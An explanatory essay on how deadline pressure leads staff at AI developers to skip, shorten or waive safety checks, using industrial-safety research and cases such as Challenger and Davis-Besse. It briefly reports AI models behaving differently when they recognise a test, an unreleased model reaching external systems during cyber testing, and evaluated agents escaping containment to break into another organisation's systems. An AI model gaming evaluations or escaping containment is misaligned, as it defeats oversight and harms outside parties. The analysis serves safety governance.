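# Production pressure and the overriding of safeguards at AI developers

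## What counts as a violation, and which safeguards are at stake

Production pressure is the pressure to keep to a schedule, an output target or a competitive position, and it makes safety work start to look like delay. Accident researchers have studied its effects for decades in nuclear power, rail, shipping, and oil and gas. The companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now face a similar problem. Each has published a policy on how it tests models for dangerous abilities and what protections it adds when it finds them, but each also has competitors and launch dates. When testing conflicts with a launch date, someone in the company can shorten the test, grant an exception, overrule the finding or rewrite the rule. These acts are easy to confuse, but they call for different remedies.

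### Errors and violations

The distinction between errors and violations comes from industrial safety. Web guidance on human failure from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, defines an error as an action or decision that the person did not intend, and a violation as a deliberate deviation from a rule or procedure. Pressing the wrong button and forgetting a step are both errors. So is doing the wrong thing in the belief that it is right, which can look like defiance. HSE's *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (HSG48, 1999) describes an operator who ignored the high-level alarms on a tank he was filling. Filling normally took about half an hour, so he reasoned that the tank could not be full yet. He did not know that the tank had a new, wider inlet pipe, and it overflowed.

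An evaluator at an AI developer who accidentally tests last week's version of a model has made an error. A colleague who knows it is last week's version but files the result anyway because the launch is tomorrow has committed a violation, although the paperwork may be identical in both cases.

HSG48 divides violations into routine, situational and exceptional ones.

A violation is routine when it has become a group's normal way of working. The inquiry into the Clapham rail crash found that maintenance practices had decayed until staff routinely ignored the prescribed method for certain tasks, and that poor supervision let this continue. Similarly, an AI developer might require a second engineer to review every change to the filter that blocks dangerous requests, but the team might have got into the habit of approving one another's changes without reading them. A new hire would learn to see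 this as normal.

A situational violation comes from the pressures of the job, such as too little time, too few people or the wrong equipment. HSE's example is a steel erector who fell 20 metres to his death. He had access to a harness, but there was nowhere on the structure to attach it. At an AI developer, a rule might require outside biologists to test whether a model can help with weapons. If no biologist is free until Thursday and the launch is on Wednesday, in-house staff might run the tests instead, and someone might mark the external review as complete.

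Exceptional violations are rare and happen when something has already gone wrong. People knowingly take a risk to solve a new problem, and wrongly judge that the benefit outweighs the risk. At Chernobyl in 1986, the reactor's power fell dangerously low during a test. The operators should have abandoned the test, but they and the engineers improvised to continue it. A comparable violation at an AI developer would be if a model unexpectedly reached an outside network during an internal trial and the engineers on shift disabled the automatic shutdown to keep the run going and observe the model.

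The types of violation are best read as descriptions of circumstances, and one act can fit two of them. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, the psychologist James Reason uses Chernobyl to illustrate both situational and exceptional violations. He also points out that a shortcut people first take out of necessity can become a habit once they find it easier.

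A violation does not require bad intent. HSE attributes most violations to a wish to get the job done despite the constraints, and sabotage is very rare. According to Reason, people intend the non-compliance but not the harm that sometimes follows. The Chernobyl crew were testing a safety device, a generator meant to bridge the two or three minutes before standby diesels could power the emergency cooling pumps. An engineer who skips a check can likewise commit a violation while sincerely believing that the model is harmless, and may even be right about the model.

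Managers and planners can commit violations too. Reason describes a survey at a large petrochemical plant in north-west England, where 56 per cent of operators and 51 per cent of managers used informal, home-made procedures in place of the official ones. Planners can also build a violation into the work before a shift begins. The Chernobyl test plan, for example, included disconnecting the emergency core cooling system. *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022), a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates British nuclear sites, includes analysts, managers and directors who may never touch the plant among the people whose effect on safety a site must consider. At an AI developer, most violations would come from managers and executives, because they decide how long a test runs and whether a model ships.

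### The safeguards between training and release

A safeguard is any test, review, technical restriction or monitoring that a developer relies on to keep a model's risk acceptable. The order of these safeguards varies by company, and some testing happens during training, but the usual sequence is roughly as follows.

Staff first run capability evaluations, which are standardised tests of what a model can do, including harmful things such as helping with a cyberattack. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with more than 100 expert contributors, warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

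The next safeguard is red-teaming, in which people or automated systems act as adversaries and look for ways around the model's restrictions. Unlike a fixed test, a red team can adapt to what it finds, but its results depend heavily on effort and vary with the number of attack rounds and the tools available. Bengio and colleagues add that a red team's failure to find problems does not show that the risk is low, particularly if the team had limited access or resources. Losing time probably weakens red-teaming more than any other safeguard in the sequence.

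The developer compares the results with thresholds in its safety framework, the published policy on which capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each level of capability requires. Most of these policies use "if-then" commitments, which require the company to have certain protections in place if a model can do a certain thing. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets out two levels. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and it needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and it needs such safeguards during development as well.

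Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, a review body of company leaders from several departments, judges what "sufficiently" means. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation or call for stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership then makes the final decision, which is the release gate, the point at which a named person or body must approve a model before deployment.

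Who must give approval varies. In the table of company frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compiled, Nvidia, a chipmaker that also develops models, requires approval from a business-unit leader at the second-highest of its five risk scores and from an independent committee only at the highest. The business-unit leader is presumably also responsible for the schedule.

An override is a decision to proceed against a safety finding, or without an approval that the rules required. If OpenAI's leaders released a model against the advisory group's recommendation, that would be an override but not necessarily a violation, because OpenAI's framework gives them the decision.

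After release, the company monitors how the model is used. Filters screen requests and answers, and other tools look for patterns of misuse so that the company can cut off the user. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes protections in training, deployment and later monitoring as layers, each of which can catch what another misses.

The safeguards at stake also include restrictions on internal use, because some dangers arise before a model is released. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, and OpenAI responded by tightening its sandboxes (the sealed environments in which it runs models), network access and permissions.

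### What the law requires

These safeguards began as voluntary measures, and much of the system is still voluntary. Sixteen developers promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and by November 2025 at least 12 companies had one. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks and no standardised external audits. They also found no established way to check, before release, a developer's own decision that a risk is acceptable.

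California now requires large AI developers to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The requirement comes from Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and places the heaviest duties, including this one, on those with annual revenue above $500 million. By the time they deploy a new model, these large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Developers must report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains that the law took effect on 1 January 2026 and that the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties.

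SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the company sets thresholds, applies protections, uses third parties and reviews all this when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. The statute leaves the details to the developer, with no minimum length for a test or minimum level for a threshold, so how much a developer is legally bound to do depends on how much it promises.

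The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, directly requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate that risk, according to a European Commission statement quoted by ASIS International. The Commission expects this to affect only a small number of providers of the most advanced models. A Code of Practice explains how to comply. The Code is voluntary, although the Act is binding, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes. Companies that sign the Code must give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and protections before putting the model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, with a further year allowed for models released before August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

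Large developers must now keep and follow a framework under California law, and assess and mitigate systemic risk under EU law. They must publish or report some of the results. They still largely decide for themselves which tests to run, how much time to allow for them, what powers the review body has, and who decides whether to release a model.

### Four ways to launch on time

Suppose a framework requires red-teaming for biological misuse before every release. Earlier models got two months of testing, but the next launch is ten days away.

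If the company releases the model without the test while the rule is still in force and nobody has waived it, the company violates the rule.

A developer can also obtain an exception, in which someone inside the company with the authority to waive a requirement does so for one model, ideally in writing and with reasons. The rule itself still stands. If the framework gives nobody the authority to waive a test, skipping it is a violation even if someone signed off. Some rules include their own exemptions. The EU Code requires independent outside evaluation but, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, exempts a signatory if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

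Third, the company can delete or narrow the biological test in its framework, then release the model in full compliance with what is left. Such a revision is not a violation, whatever its merits. Companies do revise these documents, sometimes for good reasons. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in its framework, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025).

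Or the company can run the test in ten days instead of the two months it used to take. It can then truthfully say it ran the test, and if the framework requires the test without specifying its length or depth, the company has complied. This may also be the hardest of the four to detect from outside, because there is no waiver or amended text to find.

California's law treats the four cases differently. Releasing without the test would breach the duty to comply with the framework. An exception is lawful only if the framework allows it. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The ten-day test triggers no specific duty, though the company must still summarise its assessments and may not make materially misleading statements about its compliance. Classifying a reported case therefore requires knowing what the rule said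 at the time, who could waive it, and roughly what the same test involved for earlier models.

### Claims that rest on a procedure

Most of these safeguards consist of people following written instructions. Even an automatic filter works only as long as staff leave it switched on and review changes to it. A developer that calls a model acceptably safe because its red team examines every model before release is claiming both that the examination would catch the danger and that the red team carried it out as written. Even good evidence for the first claim doesn't support the second.

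British nuclear regulators do not let a site assume the second claim. A nuclear operator must produce a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the plant is acceptably safe for its stated use. Under the principles ONR's inspectors apply, a safety case may rely on a person's action only if that person has enough time, adequate information and suitable training, and, at existing facilities, only if written procedures exist "and compliance with them is assured". ONR also reads British workplace law as requiring risk assessments to consider the chance of people acting outside established procedures. HSE lists the assumption that people will always follow procedures among the common pitfalls in managing human failure. Another is the argument that well-motivated staff are not prone to deliberate violations, which is relevant to AI developers whose staff often joined because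 they care about safety.

AI developers face no equally demanding test. Bengio and colleagues list how far companies meet their voluntary commitments as a gap in the evidence. The closest provision in SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe the internal governance practices that ensure the framework is implemented, but the developer chooses those practices.

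## How deadlines lead people to break rules

Whether people carry out a check as written depends partly on what they lose by doing it. When a test delays a launch, the launch manager can name the consequences, such as lost sales or a week in which customers try a rival's model. Skipping the test may cause harm, but perhaps months later and mostly to strangers. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, Reason sets out the two sides as a balance sheet. Breaking the rule immediately saves time, meets the deadline and gets the job done, while an accident or punishment seems remote. *Catching them at it* (Iszatt-White, 2007), an ethnographic study of road maintenance, likewise identifies a class of risks whose known outcomes people underestimate.

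A sensible person who judges the odds correctly can still make a bad decision under a deadline. Suppose a two-week test would cost a company $10 million in delayed sales, and skipping it carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of releasing a fault that does $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, ten times the cost of waiting. But if the company expects to pay for only 5 per cent of any damage, its own expected loss is $5 million, and skipping the test looks like a saving. A manager whose bonus depends on the launch date has an even stronger incentive to skip it.

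People misjudge the risk of skipping a check because most skipped checks have no visible consequences, and they treat that as evidence that the risk is low. The standard example is the space shuttle *Challenger* disaster. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) recount in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* that engineers had seen erosion in the rubber O-rings sealing the booster rockets on 14 of the previous 24 missions. The shuttle had survived each time, and managers stopped treating erosion as a fault to fix before the next flight. On the eve of the January 1986 launch, engineers worried that the seals would fail at the forecast temperature of −1°C, but they had too little test data to judge how the seals behaved below 12°C. Managers asked them to prove that launching was dangerous, then went ahead with the launch.

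*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a reversal of the burden of proof. Engineers once had to show that a flight was safe, but by 1986 they had to show that it was unsafe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the underlying process the normalisation of deviance, in which a group gradually accepts departures from its own standards because no harm seems to follow.

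Twenty-four safe flights are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Even if every flight carried a 12 per cent chance of disaster, a run of 24 safe flights would happen about one time in twenty. Rarer dangers are harder to learn about. If a type of failure occurs once in a thousand launches, a company has a 98 per cent chance of not seeing it in its first 20.

A shortcut may also be harmless until somebody else makes a mistake. Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues argue in *Bending The Rules* that people who break a rule almost always assume that everyone else is following the rules. A maintenance worker who skips the test for flammable gas comes to no harm until a colleague drops a hammer and makes a spark. The risk of a shortcut therefore depends on what other people do, which the person taking it usually cannot see.

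### Rasmussen's model of drift

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen presents a general model of work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. Crossing one leads to economic failure, crossing another to an unacceptable workload, and crossing the third to unsafe performance. Inside the space, people have plenty of freedom in how they do a job, and they constantly try small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of gas molecules.

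People vary how they do their work, and two steady pressures give that variation a direction. Managers push for efficiency to avoid economic failure, and workers look for easier ways to do the job to avoid being overloaded. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the boundary of safe performance, and an accident may happen if people cross that boundary and cannot get back.

People can usually tell when money or energy is running out, but the limit of safe operation is much harder to notice, particularly in a plant with several independent layers of protection. If someone disables one layer, the others still hold, so nothing visibly changes. Rasmussen concludes that under constant cost pressure such defences are likely to degrade systematically over time. Eventually an ordinary variation in someone's behaviour sets off the accident. If that person had acted differently, something else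 would very likely have set it off later.

Rasmussen's main illustration is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in March 1987 after leaving Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. His map of the causes includes excess cargo, excess passengers, a changed docking procedure and time pressure from operations managers. Reason adds that the ship had two officers to supervise three widely spaced operations, and that the master assumed the doors were shut unless someone told him otherwise. Management had earlier refused to pay for warning lights on the bridge, which the company fitted to other ferries in the fleet after the accident for a few hundred pounds each. Most of these decisions saved a little time or money, and the people making them were in different departments, where they could not easily see how the decisions combined.

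Rasmussen gives reason to doubt that stricter enforcement of rules would solve the problem. People practically never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by doing exactly that. Even nuclear operators repeatedly modify their instructions, which he considers quite rational given their workload and timing. He prefers to make the boundary of safe operation visible to the people working near it. Widening the safety margin helps less than one might expect, because people adapt and use it up. Campaigns for a better safety culture counter the drift toward the boundary only as long as they continue.

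Rasmussen's evidence for the model comes from court reports on disasters such as Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. Companies that faced the same pressures without an accident don't appear in such reports, so the model gives a plausible account of how drift happens but can't be used to predict how often or how fast it happens.

### Asking people why they break rules

Surveys avoid that problem, since researchers can question workers who have never had an accident. The best-known numbers come from offshore oil and gas, where Hudson and colleagues report a study of 182 operators and supervisors in the North Sea. Four factors together explained 64 per cent of the variance in rule-breaking, meaning the differences between people in how much they did it (the same paper elsewhere gives 62 per cent):

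- the expectation that people will have to bend rules to get the work done;
- "powerfulness", the feeling of being skilled and experienced enough to manage without the procedure;
- seeing opportunities for shortcuts or better methods;
- poor planning, which leaves people solving problems as they arise.

A deadline is not on the list, but it can easily act through the first and last items. People working to a schedule with no slack learn to expect that they will have to cut something to finish on time, and a badly planned job ends in a rush.

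The researchers also tested the common theory that people are lazy and break rules unless supervisors catch and punish them. It explained only 20 per cent of the variance, and adding it to the four factors raised the total from 62 to 67 per cent. Good intentions were also a poor predictor, since offshore workers generally meant to follow the rules but broke them anyway.

An earlier offshore study by two of the same researchers asked people about their history of rule-breaking and how they felt about it. About 44 per cent said they had broken rules recently. Another 34 per cent, whom the researchers call "wolves in sheep's clothing", had not, but would have had no great difficulty doing so. An audit of past compliance would have found nothing wrong with this second group. The paper gives no sample size for these figures, and the percentages would fit a group of only 71 people.

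Reason repeats the 64 per cent result approvingly, but his own chapter gives grounds to doubt it. He defines "expectation" as a person's estimate of how likely they are to behave in a certain way, such as by violating a rule. If the study measured expectation this way, part of the result is unsurprising, because people who expect to break rules are likely to do so. Hudson and colleagues do not explain how they measured violations. If workers reported their own violations, the same person supplied both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. Causation may also run the other way, since someone who has broken rules for years will expect to break them again.

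The weak result for supervision also doesn't apply to a company where nobody checks whether the tests took place. Hudson and colleagues explain that Shell's companies had already largely solved their problems with supervision and punishment, so more effort on either would achieve little.

Self-reports of rule-breaking carry some information about danger. Hudson and colleagues cite a survey of 1,656 drivers in which people who admitted to more deliberate violations were also more likely to have been in accidents, after the researchers allowed for age, gender and exposure. Admitted errors and lapses did not predict accidents. Such surveys can show which attitudes accompany rule-breaking and where a company might look for trouble, but they cannot establish that a particular deadline caused a particular violation, and they miss whatever people prefer not to admit.

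### When the job and the rule conflict

Studies of a single occupation get closer to causes. *The Role of Procedural Violations in Railway Accidents*, a doctoral thesis (Free, 1994), examined a serious problem with violations among British Rail's shunters, the workers who couple wagons together. Reason explains that the rule book forbade shunters to stand between wagons while an engine was pushing them together. But on some wagons the coupling was too short to reach unless the buffers were compressed, which happened only for a moment as the wagons met, so the only immediate way to do the job was to break the rule. Several shunters died each year, trapped between the buffers.

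Reason thinks such conflicts become more common as a technology matures. After each accident someone adds a prohibition, so fewer actions are permitted, but finishing the work on time may require the same actions as before. An AI developer could create the same conflict by adding a test after every incident without adding time to the schedule. Staff would then have to skip something, with no written guidance on what to skip.

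Morgan, Abbott and colleagues (2016) describe an analysis of ten years of Australian railway incidents in which time pressure, heavy workload and distraction were associated with lapses of attention and memory, while violations were associated with social factors such as group norms. Deadlines may mainly make people careless rather than lead them to break rules. Or they may affect violations earlier, by shaping what a team comes to see as normal, so that people later take the shortcut even without a deadline. If norms do explain the effect, postponing one launch will not restore a check that the team stopped taking seriously a year earlier.

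*Identifying violation-provoking conditions in a healthcare setting* used observation and interviews with 23 consultants to study why anaesthetists break rules. It traced violations to the nature of the rule, the situation, and the anaesthetists themselves, as individuals and as a profession.

### The review of 33 studies

Barkett and colleagues rely on a broader source, a review by Sedlar and colleagues of 33 studies from hazardous industries. Barkett and colleagues say that the review found consistent evidence of these dynamics in every sector it examined, and that this suggests the dynamics come from how organisations manage risk under competitive pressure, but the review supports a weaker claim.

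Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021 for papers using the terms "normalization of deviance" or "risk normalization". They found 147 distinct papers and kept 33, of which 14 dealt with healthcare, nine with energy and the process industries, and ten with other fields such as rail, aviation and firefighting. Production pressure was among the most common themes and appeared in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers. For example, clinicians disconnected monitors before patients had fully woken from anaesthesia so that the operating theatre would be free sooner. Operators at a chemical plant broke procedure to meet rising targets, and train drivers said they were more tempted to take shortcuts when running late.

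But a search for papers about the normalisation of deviance will mostly find papers by people who think the concept explains something. Of the 33 studies Sedlar and colleagues reviewed, 21 used secondary data, and many were conceptual articles with no new findings. Only one was about nuclear power, and it was conceptual. A single researcher did the coding, and the team used no formal tool to assess the studies' quality. They call their model preliminary and untested. Their review shows that specialists in many industries recognise the pattern, and some regulators do too. CER's *Safety Culture Threat*, from Canada's energy regulator, lists production pressure as one of four threats to an organisation's defences. It is still unknown how often deadlines lead to violations.

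### Davis-Besse: an inspection against a schedule

There is little systematic evidence from nuclear power, so this section has to rely more on individual cases. One of the best documented is from Davis-Besse, a plant near Toledo, Ohio, run by FirstEnergy.

In February 2001, Duke Energy inspected the lid of a reactor at its Oconee plant for signs of leaking coolant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, later cited this inspection in its *Order Modifying License*. In August 2001, the NRC issued a bulletin about cracks in the nozzles that pass through reactor lids. It wanted the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December.

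FirstEnergy wanted to keep Davis-Besse running, but NRC staff prepared an order that would have forced the plant to shut down by the end of 2001. The plan, set out in an NRC memo, was to issue the order five days after the commissioners received notice. To restart, FirstEnergy would have had to demonstrate reasonable assurance that the nozzles were free of significant defects. According to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, the company resisted and the staff agreed to a compromise. The staff judged that they had enough information to justify operation until 16 February 2002, about six weeks past the original deadline. NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* records that the plant began a refuelling outage that day, so FirstEnergy could inspect and refuel in the same shutdown.

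On 7 March, FirstEnergy found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the steel lid. It had gone through 6 of the lid's 6½ inches, according to NIRS. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, calls this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

The NRC and its Inspector General agreed that staff had considered money when they allowed the delay, but disagreed about how much it had counted. In December 2002, the Inspector General concluded that staff did so in large part because they worried about the financial effects on FirstEnergy, according to ENR, a construction trade magazine. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, sharply criticised the report. In its formal reply, NRC (2003), the agency conceded that staff had considered the cost of an unscheduled shutdown. It described this as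 consistent with its goal of reducing unnecessary regulatory burden, and stressed that the bulletin itself served public health and safety.

The Inspector General's finding is about the regulator, so FirstEnergy's motives must be inferred. The inference is not difficult, because a shut-down plant earns nothing and the company resisted shutting down. The pressure also reached the regulator, whose job was to resist it. The regulator agreed to move the deadline, so FirstEnergy did not violate it.

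The six-week delay probably made little difference to the size of the hole. GAO reproduces a picture of rust and boric acid on the lid that was shown to the NRC's resident inspector during the plant's refuelling outage in 2000. The visible warning was therefore nearly two years old, and a December inspection would presumably have found much the same damage. More generally, a judgement that waiting is safe can only cover the problems people are looking for. The bulletin was about cracks in nozzles, so an estimate of the risk of a few more weeks of cracking could not have included the hole that the plant found in the lid.

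### What changes at an AI developer

Delay probably hurts an AI company more than a nuclear plant in some ways and less in others. Barkett and colleagues argue that competition among a handful of developers, and between the United States and China, creates pressure with few precedents outside wartime. Product cycles are also short. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant had refuelling outages in 2000 and 2002, whereas an AI developer may launch several models in a single year. Its staff are therefore tempted to skip checks more often, and the habit can form faster. A month of testing also takes up a larger share of the time before a model is obsolete. However, an AI company that delays a launch can usually keep selling its previous model, while a nuclear plant loses revenue when its reactor is shut down for inspection.

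AI engineers who take risks are also further from the harm than railway shunters were. A shunter who stood between two wagons could be crushed, whereas an engineer who shortens a test for biological misuse is in no more danger than anyone else. If harm follows, investigators may never trace it to the test. Personal fear must have restrained some shunters, but it does very little to restrain the engineer.

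Uneventful launches give AI developers false confidence, as uneventful shuttle flights gave NASA. Barkett and colleagues add that developers treat good scores on standard tests as evidence of safety, even though models have scored well while behaving in worrying ways that the tests did not measure. New safeguards can make this overconfidence worse. Sedlar and colleagues describe how workers may think a new protective measure has solved the problem and then cut back on older precautions. A developer with a better filter for dangerous requests might similarly decide that it needs less red-teaming.

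AI companies do, however, get some obvious warnings. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's own report on a July 2026 incident in which AI agents being evaluated escaped containment and broke into another organisation's live systems. Such an incident can suddenly raise everyone's estimate of the risk. The effect may not last, since in one study reviewed by Sedlar and colleagues, departures from procedure tended to increase with the time since the last accident.

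The largest difference from nuclear power is that AI developers do not know where the boundary of safe operation lies. Rasmussen notes that engineers can analyse a reactor in advance and specify what safe operation requires, because the hazard is well defined and the plant's structure limits how an accident can unfold. Nobody has a comparable model of an AI catastrophe, so nobody can calculate whether ten days of red-teaming is enough. Barkett and colleagues observe that where no mature standard exists, whatever the industry does becomes the standard. If every developer cuts a two-month test to ten days, ten days becomes normal and nobody has broken a rule, so counting violations would miss the change.

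AI developers also know far more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge. They employ safety teams and publish research on how their own tests fail. This ought to help, but the North Sea workers had good intentions too, and Hudson and colleagues found that highly motivated people are more likely to spot a shortcut and take it.

Barkett and colleagues accept that their evidence is consistent with drift but does not prove it, because a company that relaxes a requirement may have learned that the requirement was pointless. As a partial test, they propose comparing successive versions of companies' safety policies with the events around them. The changes should follow new information about safety if the companies are learning, and competitors' moves if they are drifting.

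## What a skipped or shortened check does to a safety claim

Even occasional rule-breaking can do a lot of damage to a safety claim, and simple arithmetic shows how much.

Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw. A check that staff carry out properly misses the flaw with probability m, and staff skip the check with probability v (for "violation"). The flaw gets through if staff skip the check, or if they do the check and it misses. The total probability is

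(1 − v)m + v

If a proper check misses one dangerous flaw in a hundred, m is 0.01. If staff skip one check in twenty, v is 0.05, and a dangerous flaw gets through with probability 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.0595. That is about six times the 1 per cent the company would quote if it assumed staff never skipped the check. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real developer.

Most of the 5.95 per cent comes from skipped checks, so a better test would lower it only slightly. If the test missed only one flaw in a thousand, 5.1 per cent of flaws would still get through. Halving the rate of skipping would cut the figure to 3.5 per cent. If a company claims a 1 per cent miss rate, skipping about one check in a hundred is enough to double the true figure.

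An average value of v can also understate how often staff skip the check on the launches that matter most. Suppose staff never skip the check when a project is on time, but skip it a quarter of the time when a project is late, and one project in five is late. The average is still 5 per cent, but a flaw in a late model has a 26 per cent chance of getting through.

Strictly, v should be the chance that staff skip the check on a dangerous model. This could be lower than the overall skip rate if they mostly skip checks on models they have good reason to think harmless. It could also be higher, because a model that has caused trouble throughout development is more likely to be late.

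### Two checks and one deadline

If two independent checks each miss 10 per cent of flaws, and staff always do both, 1 per cent of flaws get past the pair. But if deadlines lead staff to skip both checks 5 per cent of the time, 5.95 per cent of flaws get past (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.0595).

Most of the added risk comes from skipping both checks at once. If staff skipped each check 5 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons, a flaw would get past each one with probability 0.145 and past both with probability 0.021. A shared deadline that leads staff to skip both together makes a flaw nearly three times as likely to get past both, even though they skip each check just as often.

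A third check on the same schedule would help little. If it also missed 10 per cent of flaws, and was removed whenever the deadline removed the other two, the overall share of flaws missed would fall only from 5.95 to 5.1 per cent. If the third check were independent and the deadline could not remove it, the share would fall to 0.6 per cent.

An AI developer's safeguards are less independent than a diagram of separate layers suggests, because capability evaluations, red-teaming and the final review all have to finish before the same launch date. If training overruns by three weeks, each may lose time, and the same executive may decide how much. The final reviewers also depend on the earlier tests, because they can't weigh results from any that were skipped.

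Nuclear analysts call these problems dependency. ONR distinguishes direct dependency, in which one failure makes the next more likely, from indirect dependency, in which a common factor such as a team's high workload affects several actions. It expects operators to look for links between actions, such as the same staff doing similar tasks close together in time, and to weaken them, for example by giving some steps to someone else. Analysts also set a lower limit on the probability of human failure that they can claim for a whole accident sequence, even if multiplying the separate probabilities gives a smaller figure. Inspectors may ask for further justification if a site claims a figure below one in 100,000.

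### Testing time and testing effort

Shortening a check raises m rather than v. A simple model shows by how much. Suppose testers find flaws at a constant rate, and a flaw takes 60 days to find on average. The probability of finding it within t days is then

1 − e^(−t/60)

Seven days of testing would find about 11 per cent of such flaws, and 180 days about 95 per cent. These periods are close to the testing times reported for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4 respectively. A company that cut a two-month test to ten days would find 15 per cent instead of 63 per cent, so the miss rate for the two-month test would no longer apply.

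However, calendar time is only a proxy for effort. If more testers, better tools or automated attacks made testing ten times faster, seven days would equal 70 days of the original process and find about 69 per cent of flaws. A shorter test can therefore be better than the longer one it replaces. But to match 180 days of the original process in a week, the company would need to test about 26 times faster.

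Some work is also hard to speed up. Ten teams trying the same attacks do not learn ten times as much as one, and an outside biologist still has to read the model's answers. If the testers find a problem, engineers need time to fix it and test the model again. Extra time alone does not help either. ONR tells inspectors to check whether a safety case relies too heavily on extra time without identifying what would reveal the mistake in that time, such as a new alarm or a shift change. By the same reasoning, a model left on a server for six months has not been tested by the wait.

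The constant-rate model also assumes that every flaw is equally hard to find. Suppose instead that half of flaws take 6 days to find on average and half take 114, keeping the overall average at 60. A week of testing would then find 69 per cent of the easy flaws but only 6 per cent of the hard ones. The testers would have found many flaws, and managers could easily take this as a sign that the test had been thorough.

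Analysts in the nuclear industry have sometimes used curves relating time to human reliability in place of a detailed study of the task. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation advises caution with such curves because they have turned out to be invalid in at least two cases. An AI developer would need data on when its testers found past flaws before it could trust a curve like the one above.

### What HEART measures

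Nuclear engineers have long estimated how often people fail at a task, a practice known as human reliability analysis. One widely used method, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), explicitly accounts for time pressure. Jerry Williams introduced HEART in 1985 while working for Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board.

Bell and Holroyd (2009), in *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, explain how it works. The analyst assigns the task to one of nine general types, each with a basic probability of failure. The analyst then decides which of 38 "error producing conditions" apply. Each condition has a multiplier, which is the most it can raise the probability. Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues (2021), in *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART*, reproduce the full list, which includes:

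- a shortage of time for detecting and correcting errors (×11);
- a mismatch between perceived and real risk (×4);
- little or no independent checking of the output (×3);
- a conflict between immediate and long-term objectives (×2.5);
- an incentive to use other, more dangerous procedures (×2).

If a condition applies only partly, the analyst scales it down. A time shortage at half strength counts as (11 − 1) × 0.5 + 1, or 6.

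Suppose an evaluator sets up a test from a checklist, and the task fits HEART's category of following a procedure with some checking. The basic probability of failure is 0.003. A time shortage would raise it to 0.018 at half strength and 0.033 at full strength. Adding the full effect of an incentive to take a more dangerous route would double the full-strength figure to 0.066, or about one failure in 15 attempts.

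HEART is supported by more evidence than most such methods. Bell and Holroyd describe a trial in which 30 practitioners, ten using HEART and the rest using two other methods, assessed 30 tasks whose true failure rates the researchers knew. All three methods produced estimates that correlated significantly with the true rates. But two assessors can produce very different estimates for the same task, because each has to judge how strongly a condition applies. HEART also doesn't model dependency between errors, so on its own it would leave out the effect of one deadline on several checks.

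Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, later reviewed about 25,000 papers and other sources to check whether the multipliers still held. Only 180 papers met their standards. They revised six conditions, none from the list above, and kept the figure of about 11 for time pressure. They kept multipliers that no new evidence challenged, even if no new evidence supported them. Bell and Williams say nobody has systematically researched the conflict between short-term and long-term objectives, although they recognise the demand for a "quick fix" as a familiar problem in commercial work.

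Human reliability analysis deals with unintentional failures, as Aghaei and colleagues note, so the ×2 does not measure the effect of an incentive on rule-breaking. HEART's 0.003 is roughly the chance that the evaluator loads the wrong model by accident. Doubling it does not estimate how often an evaluator notices the mistake and files the result anyway. The ×11 also needs care, because it concerns the time available to notice and correct an error. A team under intense pressure to launch on Friday can still have all of Tuesday afternoon to notice that it has loaded the wrong model.

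### Why violations seldom get a number

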